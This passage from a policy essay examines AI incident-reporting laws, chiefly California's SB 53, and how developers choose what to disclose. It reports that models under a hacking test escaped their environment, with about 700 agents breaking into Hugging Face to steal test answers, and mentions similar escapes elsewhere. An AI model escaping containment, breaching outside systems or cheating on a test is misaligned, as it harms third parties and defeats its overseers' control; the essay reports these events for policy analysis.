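The European code is likely to cover more product harm, since a single death is enough to require a report. But the developer first has to learn of the death and conclude that its model contributed. The model's contribution may itself be in dispute, as with the suicides in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

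California's law faced its first major test in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its models, including an unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment when they escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

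Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this. Nobody was injured, so only the part of the definition about deceptive models could apply, and each of its conditions was open to dispute:

- It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every means available to solve the task.
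- The attack happened during a test, although OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The damage was limited, so it was hard to show that the breach demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

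Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular. Officials often need detailed information to decide whether a model was deceptive or an incident increased the risk of catastrophe, but they receive it only if the developer has already decided that one of these is true. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

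California's first annual report may therefore be hard to interpret. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the annual report shows no critical safety incidents for 2026, that would not show that little went wrong that year.

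### Whether compulsion ends selective disclosure

A legal duty to report removes a developer's choice only for the cases the duty covers. Suppose a developer detects 2,000 cases of misuse in a year, and two meet the legal threshold. It can comply fully by reporting those two, or 0.1% of the total, to officials. It can still choose which of the other 1,998 to describe in public.

Confidentiality limits the effect further, because a developer could report a serious failure to California confidentially and, in the same week, publish a threat report about a scam it had stopped. SB 53 bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could be breaking the law if it also claimed that its controls had never failed. But the rule doesn't cover a misleading selection of scams, because scams are not catastrophic risks.

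Officials, at least, could compare a developer's confidential reports with its public ones, and ask it to correct any misleading impression the public ones give. This depends on the confidential reports reaching people who can assess them. Arnold and Llerena criticise provisions in some state laws that restrict the sharing of information about companies' internal use of models.

Compulsory reports may also be less candid than voluntary ones. California requires the developer to explain why an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, which comes close to requiring an admission. A lawyer worried about lawsuits would probably advise the company to write as little as possible, and the law allows a very short report. OpenAI's voluntary account of the Hugging Face breach gave the public more information than a confidential form would have.

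Voluntary accounts also have gaps. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the breach, but restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, which could fill these gaps if it can compel the company to answer.

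A poorly designed duty can even discourage companies from looking for problems. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so a company that carried out fewer assessments would have fewer to report. Arnold and Llerena warn about this incentive and recommend minimum standards for the assessments. SB 53 partly addresses the incentive by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers such risks, but the developers write the frameworks themselves.

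There is little evidence so far that mandatory reporting leads companies to publish only what the law requires, as some critics fear. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic published its threat report covering the longest period that September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed escapes that California did not require them to report. Anthropic maintains a voluntary safety policy alongside its legally required framework, and says the voluntary policy can go further. OpenAI moved to shorter publications in 2026, but no evidence connects this change with SB 53. The laws are new and narrow, so a broader duty could have a larger effect on what companies publish voluntarily.

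### The penalty for disclosing alone

The best argument for a legal duty to report is that it keeps developers from being put at a disadvantage for disclosing more than their competitors. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

Suppose two developers have the same misuse rate. If only one publishes its rate, customers assume the other is safer and move $30 million in purchases to it. If both publish, neither loses sales, and each saves $5 million by learning from the other's mistakes.

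| | Rival publishes | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes | Gains $5 million | Loses $30 million |
| Developer stays silent | Gains $30 million | No change |

Each developer earns more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so neither publishes. If the law made both publish, each would be $5 million better off. A developer that would never publish alone might therefore support a law that required every developer to publish.

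OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with this. It opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. But after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Once it had taken the blame for its own incident, it had more to gain from a rule that also exposed other companies' incidents. It may also have expected California to tighten the law anyway and wanted a say in how.

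The argument applies only where the law requires reporting. SB 53 doesn't apply to developers whose models fall below the computing threshold, so a large company could still lose customers to a smaller one that reports nothing. It also doesn't cover ordinary fraud, so a company that published its fraud rate would still be the only one doing so. California's annual totals will be anonymous, which protects companies from embarrassment but means customers can't use the totals to choose the safer product.

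A broader duty could also solve the problem of selection without exposing every case. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies anonymise and aggregate them. For misuse, the law could require each developer to publish every six months how many cases it had detected, investigated and written up, and how many active accounts it had. The Digital Services Act already requires regular public totals of routine enforcement, though a template for AI developers would need categories that fit chatbots and agents. The totals would still depend on how hard each developer looked for misuse, unless the law also required developers to measure their detection rates.

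*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The recommendations that the governor released in November 2026 would expand incident reporting and require independent oversight, but they are not yet law. Bills passed in California usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028.

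Illinois will begin requiring independent audits in the same year. Auditors will check whether a developer followed the procedures in its own framework and published the required reports, but they will not have to check whether its misuse figures are complete.
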